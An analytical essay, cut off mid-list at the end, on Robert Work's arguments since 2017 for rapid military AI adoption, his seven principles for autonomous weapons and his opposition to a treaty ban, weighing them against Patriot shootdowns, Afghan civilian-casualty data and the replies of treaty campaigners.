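# Robert Work's views on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command since 2017

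## Work's roles after the Pentagon and the argument for adopting military AI quickly

Robert O. Work is an American defence analyst who served as US deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest civilian post, from May 2014 to July 2017. He retired from the Marine Corps as a colonel in 2001 after 27 years and was under secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013. Since leaving the Pentagon he has argued that the United States must put artificial intelligence into its armed forces quickly or lose its military lead to China. He also opposes a treaty banning autonomous weapons, has proposed rules for using them, and thinks AI in nuclear command is more dangerous than such weapons.

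The case for adopting military AI quickly goes back to Work's time in office, when he was trying to find a new "offset". Military planners use that word for a technological advantage that makes up for an enemy's strength elsewhere, usually in numbers. As Semafor explained alongside a March 2026 interview with Work, the first American offset was nuclear weapons, which countered larger Soviet forces in Europe, and the second was precision weapons. The second advantage shrank as China and Russia built their own guided weapons and the sensors to aim them. An aide recalled that Work would put his head round the door of a Pentagon planning group and ask, "What have you come up with to screw China today?" His Third Offset Strategy sought the next advantage chiefly in AI and autonomy. If both sides' missiles are accurate, the side that finds targets and makes decisions faster has the edge.

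### Posts and business ties

In September 2017 Work returned to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank he had run in 2013 and 2014. CNAS (2017) gave his title as Distinguished Senior Fellow for Defense and National Security. In January 2018 CNAS (2018) also made him Senior Counselor for Defense and put him in charge of its task force on AI. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the military, made him a senior fellow in October 2017. From 2019 to 2021 he was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission). By October 2023 he was on the board of advisors of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that the Commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, founded to continue the Commission's work.

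Work's CNAS biography, *Robert O. Work*, lists seats on the board of directors of Raytheon, the missile maker, and the board of advisors of Govini, a data-analytics firm that works for government. In June 2020 he became chairman of both Govini and SparkCognition Government Systems, the government arm of an AI company. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, includes him in its database on the "revolving door" between the Pentagon and its contractors.

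The dates partly support that criticism. From June 2020 Work chaired two firms in the government data and AI business while helping to lead a federal commission that would ask Congress for much more AI spending. He had pushed the same programme as an official before he took these posts, so the money cannot be the source of his opinions, but the overlap is a reason to check his claims about urgency against other evidence.

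### The terms

Most of the argument about Work's views depends on how a few terms are defined, and people on both sides use those terms loosely. The Pentagon takes its definitions from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has already selected. A missile that steers itself, however advanced its guidance, is semi-autonomous if a pilot has selected the enemy aircraft it attacks.

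A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person before it continues, as an armed drone does when its crew must release the missile. If the human is on the loop instead, the machine acts alone while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships works this way in its automatic mode, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve firing.

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that leaders use to receive warning of an attack and to order or withhold nuclear strikes. It includes an officer who checks a satellite's report of a missile launch before it reaches the president.

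The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to attacking it. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends action to a person who decides. A program used at the very start of the kill chain can affect who is killed even if it never controls a weapon. The dispute over Google was more or less about this indirect role.

### The Commission

Congress created the Commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 and asked it how the country should advance AI to meet its "national security and defense needs". Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member Commission. The other members included senior figures from Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Microsoft and Google, so Work was not the only member with a commercial interest in AI.

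The members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence started work in March 2019 and reported to Congress that November. In the Commission's *Interim Report*, Schmidt and Work offered only "preliminary judgments", including that adopting AI was urgent for national security and that American use of it must follow American values. The Commission then sent Congress recommendations every quarter, and 13 provisions based on the first batch went into the defence act for fiscal 2021. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, sued for access to the Commission's records and meetings, and in June 2020 a federal court ruled that the Commission had to open its meetings.

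The commission sent its 751-page final report to Congress and the president on March 1, 2021, after a vote that Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) described as unanimous. Schmidt presented the main conclusions eleven days later at a House hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He said the government lacked both the organisation and the resources to win a technology competition against a committed rival, and was not prepared to defend against AI-enabled threats. He also said that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that the United States had to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

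To reach that goal, the Commission wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council reporting to the vice president, a tuition-free academy to train technologists for government service, and a domestic chip industry two generations ahead of China's. It also advised against a treaty ban on autonomous weapons and wanted only humans to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

Schmidt estimated that federal AI research would cost up to $40 billion a year within about five years, counting both defense and civilian research. Work said at the same hearing that the Pentagon should raise its spending on AI research and development to $8 billion a year by 2025. Civilian research funding was to start at $2 billion in 2022 and double every year, reaching $32 billion by 2026.

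Members of both parties praised the report. John Davisson of EPIC told Nextgov (*Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics*, 2021) that he agreed with the report's call for better privacy assessments but was disappointed by its handling of human rights and of limits on government AI.

### Work's argument to Congress

Much of what Work told Congress was the Commission's view and not his in particular. In the *Joint Written Testimony* of Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), the witnesses said they were appearing "on behalf of the full group of commissioners". Work used the words "The Commission fears" to introduce the warning that the armed forces would lose their technical advantage within the next decade unless they adopted AI faster "across all their military missions". In the same passage he said that AI would make targeting more precise and so reduce civilian casualties, and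 he gave no figures for this in his statement.

Work's own emphasis also shows in what he told members of Congress. At a September 2020 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), he ended his statement by saying that AI was coming whatever they did, and that the country had to "out-innovate, out-invest, out-strategize, and outwit our competitors". In March 2021, Representative Peter Welch asked what this meant for the big ships and aircraft that provide jobs in members' districts. Work answered the question after noting that the report did not specifically discuss it.

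The answer is probably the clearest short version of his military reasoning. He said war is becoming "systems warfare", in which America's adversaries plan to win with a better network of sensors, command posts and weapons rather than ship for ship. They plan to add AI and autonomy to make that network faster. His example was a sensor with onboard machine learning that would send on only the data that matter, keeping communication links clear and speeding up every later step. A force that uses AI this way at each stage of the kill chain completes it sooner, and buying better platforms (single ships, aircraft or vehicles) may not help a force whose network is slower.

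Much of what Work proposed had nothing to do with weapons that choose targets. He also wanted AI in logistics and back offices, shared data and cloud computing, and development teams posted to the regional commands. By "AI-ready" he meant having the foundations in place to use AI widely, which is a lower bar than the term suggests.

At the March hearing, Schmidt said the United States was slightly ahead of China overall and could lose the lead within a few years. Six months earlier he had called China a peer. Spending comparisons from the period are a poor guide to which country was ahead. C4ISRNET (2018) reported that in June 2018 Representative Lamar Smith compared a Chinese investment of $7 billion in AI through 2030 with the Pentagon's "only" $600 million in 2016. But $7 billion spread over twelve years is a little under $600 million a year, so on those figures the two were about level.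 The figures are also crude, because they mix a national total with one department's unclassified budget and leave out private money. The worry about China may well have been right, but that comparison didn't support it.

### Google, Project Maven and China

Work made the competitive argument most bluntly in a quarrel with Google. As deputy secretary he had founded Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. The military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. According to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018), 21 analysts working full-time got through about 15 percent of what a single sensor system, Gorgon Stare, recorded.

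Google was one of the contractors. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Despite assurances from Google's managers, the signatories feared that the military would use the technology to refine drone strikes and other lethal attacks, Global News reported. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in the Software Ethics Casebook, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." About a dozen employees resigned. Academics published a letter in support, and Antonio Casilli, one of its first signatories, reproduced it in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018). Google announced that it would leave Maven when its contract ran out in 2019. In June 2018 it published principles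 that ruled out AI weapons but not other work for the military.

Work replied on June 26, 2018, at a conference in Washington. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* noted that he appeared on stage next to the chief executive of Govini. He said Maven was the "least objectionable" task the Pentagon could find, and that the employees had "created an enormous moral hazard to themselves". Economists use "moral hazard" for a situation in which someone takes risks because others will bear the consequences. Work seems to have meant something similar, that the engineers keep their consciences clear while soldiers or civilians elsewhere run the extra risk. He granted that the data might contribute to a death, but said it "might save 500 Americans or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians". He called the employees' reasoning "a bank shot", since people would review the software's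 output before any strike.

Work and the employees disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Work accepted that Maven "might end up with us taking a shot", and the employees' objection did not depend on the software firing a weapon. They disagreed about whether helping at the start of the kill chain makes someone responsible for the end of it, and human review does not settle that question. The figure of 500 lives was hypothetical. Heather Roff of Cambridge University objected at the same conference that counting "lives saved" hides a technology's second-, third- and fourth-order effects, including help to other countries' militaries, according to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). Christina Monaco, who worked for a Pentagon intelligence agency and did not oppose Maven, also questioned the measure, asking how many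 lives are saved by avoiding an action.

Work also alleged hypocrisy. In December 2017 Google had announced an AI research centre in Beijing, and China has a policy of "civil-military fusion", under which companies and universities are supposed to share what they know with the armed forces. According to Defense One, Work said that the Chinese military would use "anything that's going on in that center" and that he had not heard any Google employee object.

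Google had defended the centre when it opened by saying that AI "and its benefits have no borders" and that Chinese authors were already producing much of the best research. In 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the top US military officer, made a similar charge, citing "a direct benefit to the Chinese military". Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Must Put a Ban on Google Helping China*, which quotes the reply, argues that the denial was misleading even if technically accurate, because Google should have known who would benefit.

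Work's "anything" went further than his evidence, which was a Chinese policy. He did not name any research that had passed from the centre to the army. 9to5Google reported that by 2019 the centre was working on education, user experience and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. TensorFlow is free to download, so the Chinese military could get it even if Google had no office in Beijing. The remaining risk is in people and know-how, and civil-military fusion makes that a reasonable worry. But if Work was right about the centre, that would be a good reason for Google to close it, and it is much less clear why it would be a reason to stay in Maven.

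### Does the argument feed an arms race?

If American officials say they must hurry because China is hurrying, Chinese officials can say the same about the United States, and each side then takes the other's precautions as evidence that it must hurry. Some of the language used at the hearings is open to this objection. Work's "out-invest" is one example, and another commissioner, Gilman Louie, told Congress in 2021 that the country had to train its people "to be able to fight in this next arms race".

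Paul Scharre, an analyst whom Work hired at CNAS and who agrees with him on much, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. (Work's $8 billion would have been about that share in 2021.) Scharre sees an "adoption competition", in which militaries compete to put a widely available technology to use fastest. His point rebuts the idea of runaway budgets but otherwise does little to help Work's case, because Work is asking for faster adoption, and Scharre also warns that competitive pressure might force militaries to hand control to machines.

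Work's side has a serious reply. Josh Marcuse of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, gave it at the 2018 conference when he said he did not want to turn up on "a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon". If China will build these systems whatever Washington does, American restraint has a downside and no benefit. The argument therefore depends largely on whether restraint would change Chinese behaviour. The Google affair provides no evidence on that, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, and TechRadar has since reported that more than 600 employees signed a new letter against military use while the company negotiated another Pentagon contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August 2026 US defence and intelligence agencies had spent billions on AI, some of it to develop weapons that could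 work with less human control.

Work was still worried in March 2026, when he listed China's progress in AI, hypersonic missiles, cyber-warfare and space and told Semafor, "We're not keeping up." But the evidence around that interview mostly concerns failures of planning and manufacturing: two American radars, worth half a billion dollars each, that apparently had no air defences when Iran struck them, million-dollar missiles used against $20,000 drones, and a Pentagon drone programme with about 6% of the money Ukraine allocated to drone production the year before. Better software might help with some of these problems, but adopting AI quickly would not by itself keep a country from running out of missiles.

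### The risks Work names

In his testimony, Work focused on the danger of falling behind. He said the benefits depend on the military employing AI "responsibly", and he told Welch that adoption "all starts with trust", meaning that commanders will not use a system until they have seen it work. Outside the hearings he has been more specific, especially about AI in nuclear command.

Schmidt made Work sound more cautious than that. In 2020 he told the House that Work, if asked, would say that "you fundamentally don't want automatic weapon systems that fire without human intervention", and added that the US military requires a human in the loop. Schmidt's account is a poor guide to Work's position. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as a human in the loop, and Work later published seven principles for using autonomous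 weapons.

Work did not raise the possibility of advanced AI that its operators could no longer direct or shut down in his opening statements to the two hearings. In both, he talked about AI as a component to be put inside a sensor, a command network or an office. The closest he came was in 2021, when he said the Pentagon needed a way of building AI that "will do what we expect it to do on the battlefield", a concern about reliability that could apply to any new weapon.

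## Work's case for weapons that select their own targets

Work made his fullest argument about autonomous weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, which CNAS published in April 2021, a month after the Commission sent its final report to Congress. The views in it are his own, though he thanks Scharre for comments and cites emails from a fellow commissioner, Eric Horvitz. He argues that since 1943 American forces have safely used weapons that finish an attack by themselves, and that AI should make such weapons better at telling enemies from civilians. He concludes that the Pentagon should keep developing them and publish rules for using them in combat.

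### The weapons in Work's history

His history starts with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that went into action against German submarines in May 1943. It detected sound through underwater microphones around its body and steered towards the source. Heat-seeking missiles followed in 1958 and satellite-guided missiles in the Gulf War of 1991. All of these are semi-autonomous, because a person picks the target.

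The CBU-105, which American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a borderline case in that category. It is a dispenser that steers itself over a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 submunitions, or "skeets". Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find a vehicle, then attacks it. A person selects the group but not the individual vehicles. Work concedes in a note that some readers think this breaks Pentagon policy, but answers that Directive 3000.09 expressly lets operators select "specific target groups".

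Work divides the autonomous weapon systems that the United States has developed into three kinds:

- **Static search weapons** wait in one place. The CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, sat anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it heard a Soviet submarine. (The directive excludes mines, so officially CAPTOR does not count.)
- **Bounded search weapons** hunt inside a set area. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) of the early 1980s flew to where an enemy ship ought to be and, if it found nothing, searched the water the ship could have reached since launch. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a later design for finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy a target that matched its library of approved signatures.
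- **Human-supervised systems**, such as the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, can shoot down aircraft and missiles in raids too large for people to handle, with a human on the loop.

The history shows that semi-autonomous weapons are old and useful, but it offers much less evidence about autonomous ones. Of the autonomous weapon systems on Work's list, only Patriot and Aegis have a combat record. CAPTOR was meant for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened, TASM left service without being used in combat, and the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. Work also accepts that autonomous weapon systems carry a higher risk of unintended engagements than semi-autonomous ones, which is why the Pentagon has restricted what they may attack, where and for how long.

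### Would AI make fewer mistakes?

Better guidance has already removed one cause of civilian deaths. Half the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the target, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. But an accurate weapon still kills the wrong people if someone mistakes them for the target. Work calls such misidentification the biggest cause of unintended engagements and thinks AI can reduce it. According to an analysis he cites of operations in Afghanistan, misidentification caused "about half of all U.S.-caused civilian casualties" there.

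The analyst was Larry Lewis, who gave the figure in *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 paper from the research organisation CNA. According to Work's note, Lewis examined more than 1,000 incidents that harmed civilians, and in 50 percent of them the person who decided to attack had mistaken civilians for a lawful target. Lewis's paper gives neither the number of incidents nor the method for classifying them, and Work also cites an email from Lewis. The note doesn't quite match Work's main text, because half of the incidents is not the same as half of the casualties, since one incident may kill a single farmer and another may hurt more than twenty people. Either way, the figure measures how often people made mistakes, without comparing them with a machine.

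Some of the cases in CNA's paper make it hard to guess how software would compare with people. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw a group apparently digging on a nearby ridge, one of them with what looked like a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry it. The attack on them killed one and wounded four. Software might have told a sickle from a rifle, or made the same mistake. In Uruzgan in February 2010, specialists watching drone video reported children in a convoy, but the drone's crew never told the troops on the ground. Helicopters then killed or wounded 23 civilians. Better image recognition would not have helped, since people had already recognised the children.

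Lewis agrees with Work that having a person pull the trigger doesn't guarantee a good decision. But the improvements Lewis describes in Afghanistan came mostly from human work earlier in the process. From 2009, commanders studied what normal life in an area looked like and positioned snipers so that troops would need heavy weapons less. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission. Lewis also found that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons, because the procedures around them were worse. This finding is a problem for Work's argument, which relies partly on better weapons leading to fewer civilian deaths.

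Work's solution also doesn't match his problem. He says AI can improve identification "in certain domains, such as air defense and air combat", but a system that is excellent at recognising aircraft would not have helped the girls in Kunar. The Afghan figure comes from a war against fighters who wore no uniforms and lived among civilians, which Lewis considers one of the hardest settings for a machine.

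Work's example from air defence is the USS Vincennes, an American warship with Aegis, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He attributes the shootdown to the overload on the ship's commanders, who were dealing with gunboats and a feared air attack near a commercial airway, and thinks better software for combining the data "might have prevented the incident". That is plausible, but it is an argument for a decision-support system that gives better information to the person deciding, rather than for a weapon that selects its own target.

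Work had made the moral case at a public meeting of the Commission in January 2021, as Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. After saying that autonomous weapons were expected to make fewer mistakes than people, he added, "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis." The headline credits the phrase to the Commission, but it was Work's. Read literally, the statement calls for research into whether machines would kill fewer civilians, which is hard to object to. CNA's paper makes a stronger argument that if states could show that autonomous weapons put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do, the law of war might oblige them to use the weapons. Showing this would require comparing error rates, as Lewis recommends, but Work's paper does not do so.

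### The seven principles

Work thought existing policy was too vague about combat. Directive 3000.09 covers how officials develop, test and approve a weapon, but has little on how a commander's decision to use it must relate to what the weapon then does. In plain words, the principles in the CNAS paper are:

1. A responsible chain of human commanders oversees every use of these weapons and sets the objectives, rules and limits.
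2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone. Activating an autonomous weapon system is such a decision.
3. People stay responsible for the use of force and for obeying the law of war, and cannot hand that responsibility to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians there, to judge whether the attack is lawful.
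5. Once a person has started a lethal attack, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within authorised limits that include area and time.
6. If the weapon selects and attacks a target as a direct part of a lawful attack that a person deliberately chose to make, that person has exercised appropriate judgment. Keeping a human in or on the loop is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and must investigate every unintended engagement against non-combatants.

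Most of this restates existing law or good practice. The controversial parts are the permission in principle 5 for a weapon to finish an attack alone and the claim in principle 6 that the decision to start the attack provides all the human judgment required.

Work makes a practical argument, using the CBU-105 as his example. Its 40 skeets attack within seconds of release. Keeping a human in the loop would require 40 operators, each watching one skeet and approving or aborting its attack in that time. Nobody demands this for an unguided bomb. Work fears that if policy demanded it for guided weapons, commanders might go back to less precise weapons and harm more civilians.

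The argument works for the CBU-105, but that weapon is semi-autonomous. A person has selected the group of vehicles, the skeets cover an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and not much can change in a few seconds. LOCAAS could search an area some 2,300 times as large for a launcher that nobody had located. It also doesn't have the staffing problem, because a single weapon looking for a single target needs one operator at most. Work notes that a data link could have let a person approve a LOCAAS attack, but says it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Those objections are reasonable, but much weaker than the objection that a weapon would need an impossible 40 operators.

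### Where is the limit?

LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders declined to field it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration increased. Work approves of that decision and cites it as evidence of the military's caution. But his own principles may not have ruled the weapon out, because they set no numerical limits on area, duration or error. A commander could deliberately activate a LOCAAS against enemy missile launchers inside an authorised area of 62 square miles and arguably satisfy principles 5 and 6.

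Principle 4 is the most likely source of a limit because it requires the commander to know enough about the target and the surroundings. A larger search area and a longer search make it harder to know at launch who will be there when the weapon strikes. Work does not say how much knowledge is enough. He may be right to avoid a numerical limit, since 62 square miles of deep ocean could be safer than one city street, but without one, commanders and Pentagon reviewers decide where the limit is.

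Even semi-autonomous weapons raise the problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a target group but does not settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one once the formation breaks up. Work's principles don't settle it either. The attack began with a deliberate human decision, but people could argue about whether each later strike was "tied directly" to it.

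### The safety record

Work concludes that weapons with autonomous functions "have been used safely and reliably in combat for eight decades". The Patriot missile system's record is the main problem for that claim. On April 2, 2003, two Navy F/A-18 jets returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad flew into the area that a Patriot battalion was defending. According to CNA, an American early-warning aircraft was reporting them as friendly, but the Patriot did not match that report to its own radar track and misclassified the lead jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Ten days earlier, a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew.

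Work's paper does not mention these shootdowns in its text or notes, although it cites the paper in which Lewis describes the F/A-18 case. Lewis partly blames the operator, who had not checked the available information, and the planners, who had set up no safe corridors for returning aircraft. Work could fairly answer that the case supports him, because a human on the loop was little protection when there were only seconds to act. But a machine had misidentified a target in air defence, where he expects AI to help. The operator gave a deliberate order but based it on the machine's mistake, so the human decision added little independent judgment. The order would violate Principle 4 because the operator lacked information, but applying the principle probably would not have saved the pilot.

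Autonomous weapon systems should not be expected to be perfect, since people make mistakes too. Friendly fire of all kinds accounted for 19 of the 109 American casualties that Lewis counts from the 2003 fighting in Iraq, and people caused much of it by misidentifying their own side. But Work does not say how many mistakes autonomous weapon systems make per engagement or how many mistakes people make in similar conditions, and one would want to know both before calling the systems safe.

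Since 2021, the AI target recognition that Work forecast has been used in combat. Just Security describes the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, people selected the targets on their screens, and onboard AI could keep the drones on course if the radio link failed. These accounts show that the weapons exist and that armies want them, but they include no error rates, so we can't judge from them whether a V2U mistakes civilians for soldiers more or less often than a human pilot does.

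### What became of the proposal

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, but not along the lines Work had proposed. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reviewed the changes in *NOTEWORTHY*. The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added a geographic limit to the existing time limit, so the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that roams anywhere indefinitely. The new limit resembles the bounds in Work's principle 5, which also give no numbers. The revision softened the wording on testing, which must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, where the old text had "ensure". Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision made the review process clearer without imposing major new limits.

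Under that process, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapon systems before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy secretary of defense, Work's old post, can waive the review for "urgent military need". Congress has since required the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, according to a summary of the law by AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

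The gap Work had pointed out remained in January 2026. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, an Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) found that the policy covers how to develop autonomous weapons but has little on how to employ them. Deveraux argues, much as Work does, that a trained and certified staff supplies the human judgment when it plans a lawful attack, and that most restrictions should depend on the mission. Deveraux also proposes practical measures that Work did not, including a formal qualification for the people who plan these attacks, a checklist to complete before launch, and possibly a database of mishaps like the military's database for aviation. The monograph is not official policy.

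*Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered another update of the directive on June 5, 2026, due within 90 days, in a memorandum that also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. Senator Gallego's office asked the Pentagon, among other questions, how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

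This matters because Work's argument relies heavily on internal review. In the CNAS paper he treats the LOCAAS decision as proof that the military will give up a promising weapon if it is too risky. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined a related part of the review system in *Artificial Intelligence*: the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include testing, assessing and monitoring AI. As of February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

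The division does not approve autonomous weapons, so the finding is not evidence that anyone has approved a dangerous one. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations, and nine of the ten military organisations GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies or begun to, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises the audit. But the post also quotes GAO as finding the office "unlikely to fill vacant positions" during a reorganisation, and reports an Air Force complaint that contractors' models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Work's principle 4 depends on someone testing these systems and explaining their limits to commanders. Without enough people to do that, a commander could follow the approved procedure and still not know what the weapon is likely to hit.

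## The dispute over banning autonomous weapons

Work would let the Pentagon decide how much an autonomous weapon may do on its own. Campaigners for a treaty do not think any country should set its own limits, and since 2013 they have been asking governments to agree on a ban.

### The case for a treaty

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations. It had 54 member groups in 2015, when a member made the campaign's case in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and 113 by August 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*. It wants a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over every use of force. Nobody has settled how much control counts as meaningful. Roughly, campaigners want a person to understand and decide on each attack, and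 they don't think it's enough to switch on a machine that will choose targets later.

Part of their case is moral. Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalls that Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind the campaign, asked for his support in February 2013. He says it warned that robots might kill children playing with toy guns and would lack the "human compassion" that can keep soldiers from killing civilians.

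Campaigners also worry that nobody could be held accountable for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that attacks a school bus two hours later. The commander did not choose the bus, and the programmer may have had no way to foresee the mistake, so a court might find that nobody had the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. Campaigners fear an arms race too. The Scientific American article describes such a race as states pursuing short-term interests at the expense of everyone's long-term interests, including their own.

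Russell's main fear is cheap drones in very large numbers. If a person must approve each attack, the number of people available limits how fast an army can attack. Without that requirement, a few people could launch thousands of small drones at a crowd or a city, so Russell classes such swarms as weapons of mass destruction. He expects that technology developed for a national military would spread to terrorists and brutal governments. Russell sees the need for operators as a safeguard, whereas Work later argued that it would be absurd to need 40 operators for the 40 skeets of a CBU-105.

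The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, took a narrower position in May 2021. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, area, duration and place of use. These rules would prohibit the swarms that Russell fears most but allow much of Work's historical list, because Patriot attacks aircraft and missiles and the TASM attacked ships.

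### Work's attack and the replies

Work attacked the campaign in August 2019 at a conference on AI at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. He said campaigners were describing a weapon that chooses its own targets and operates unsupervised or independently of human direction. "The weapon doesn't exist!" he said, and it might never be feasible. He saw "absolutely no evidence that a western army, certainly the United States," would use one. He argued that the ban was worded so broadly that it would forbid AI that helps analysts, artillery crews and pilots find the enemy more precisely, so more soldiers and civilians would die. He said campaigners would accept those deaths "on the off chance that sometime in the future this weapon will exist", which he called "terribly unethical" and "immoral". He also said they were worrying about the wrong thing, because AI in nuclear command was much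 more alarming.

Work's claim that a ban would lead to deaths doesn't fit well with his description of the banned weapon as one that nobody has and no Western army wants. Banning only that weapon would take nothing away from Western armies, so the ban could lead to deaths only if it covered more. Work then needs to show which words in the proposal cover an analyst's software. The campaign's demand for human control probably doesn't, since the analyst still decides.

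Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, agreed that the weapons did not exist yet, and told Breaking Defense that this was the point of a "preemptive ban". She said the campaign also wanted to discuss existing weapons to decide which kinds of autonomy are acceptable. She did not think American policy was enough and wanted international law. President Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 has since supported her view by showing that a president can change such a policy.

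Russell, who was not a member of the campaign, conceded more. He agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the greatest danger, and said the objection about mass destruction "does not apply to some classes such as undersea weapons and air superiority fighters". But he thought it unreasonable to call people immoral because they differed from Work on how likely misuse or failure was, or on how many weapons countries would build. He said it would be more logical for Work to propose treaty language that allowed the beneficial uses while preventing weapons of mass destruction. Russell knew of no mechanism Work had proposed to stop countries from using small autonomous weapons in large numbers, and he could not see major powers accepting low limits on numbers if the weapons stayed legal.

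Work's seven principles of 2021 don't meet that challenge, because they are rules for American commanders and don't limit how many weapons a country may own or sell. Work's charge of immorality is also weaker than the rest of his case. It assumes that these weapons would save lives, which he called a "hypothesis" in January 2021, so people who doubt it are not choosing to let soldiers die.

### The Commission's case against a ban

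The Commission's case was calmer and more substantial. It appeared in March 2021 as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of the final report. The commissioners collectively concluded that a global ban was "not currently in the interest of U.S. or international security".

The commissioners first objected that autonomous weapons were hard to define. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and the commissioners doubted that anyone could write a clear one that did not also restrict weapons the United States already had. They also thought a ban would be impossible to verify. To show that a weapon was not autonomous, a country would have to let foreign inspectors read its code at short notice, and no country would agree to that.

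The commissioners also objected on strategic grounds. They argued that commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so the treaty would mostly restrain countries that obey the law. If allies joined and the United States did not, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together. The commissioners added in a note that no country with a mutual defence agreement with the United States had supported a ban as of March 2021.

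The commissioners said a person "can and should be held accountable" for what an autonomous weapon does. But in a note to that passage, they called the commander "clearly accountable" for a well-designed and tested system that correctly carries out the commander's intent. The campaign worries about a weapon that does not carry out that intent. For that case, the commissioners mainly told states to design and test weapons properly and to have procedures for holding individuals to account, which leaves open who would be guilty of the attack on the bus.

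The commissioners did not think the weapons were harmless. They warned that fighting at machine speed would leave less time to stop a conflict from escalating, and proposed several alternatives to a ban:

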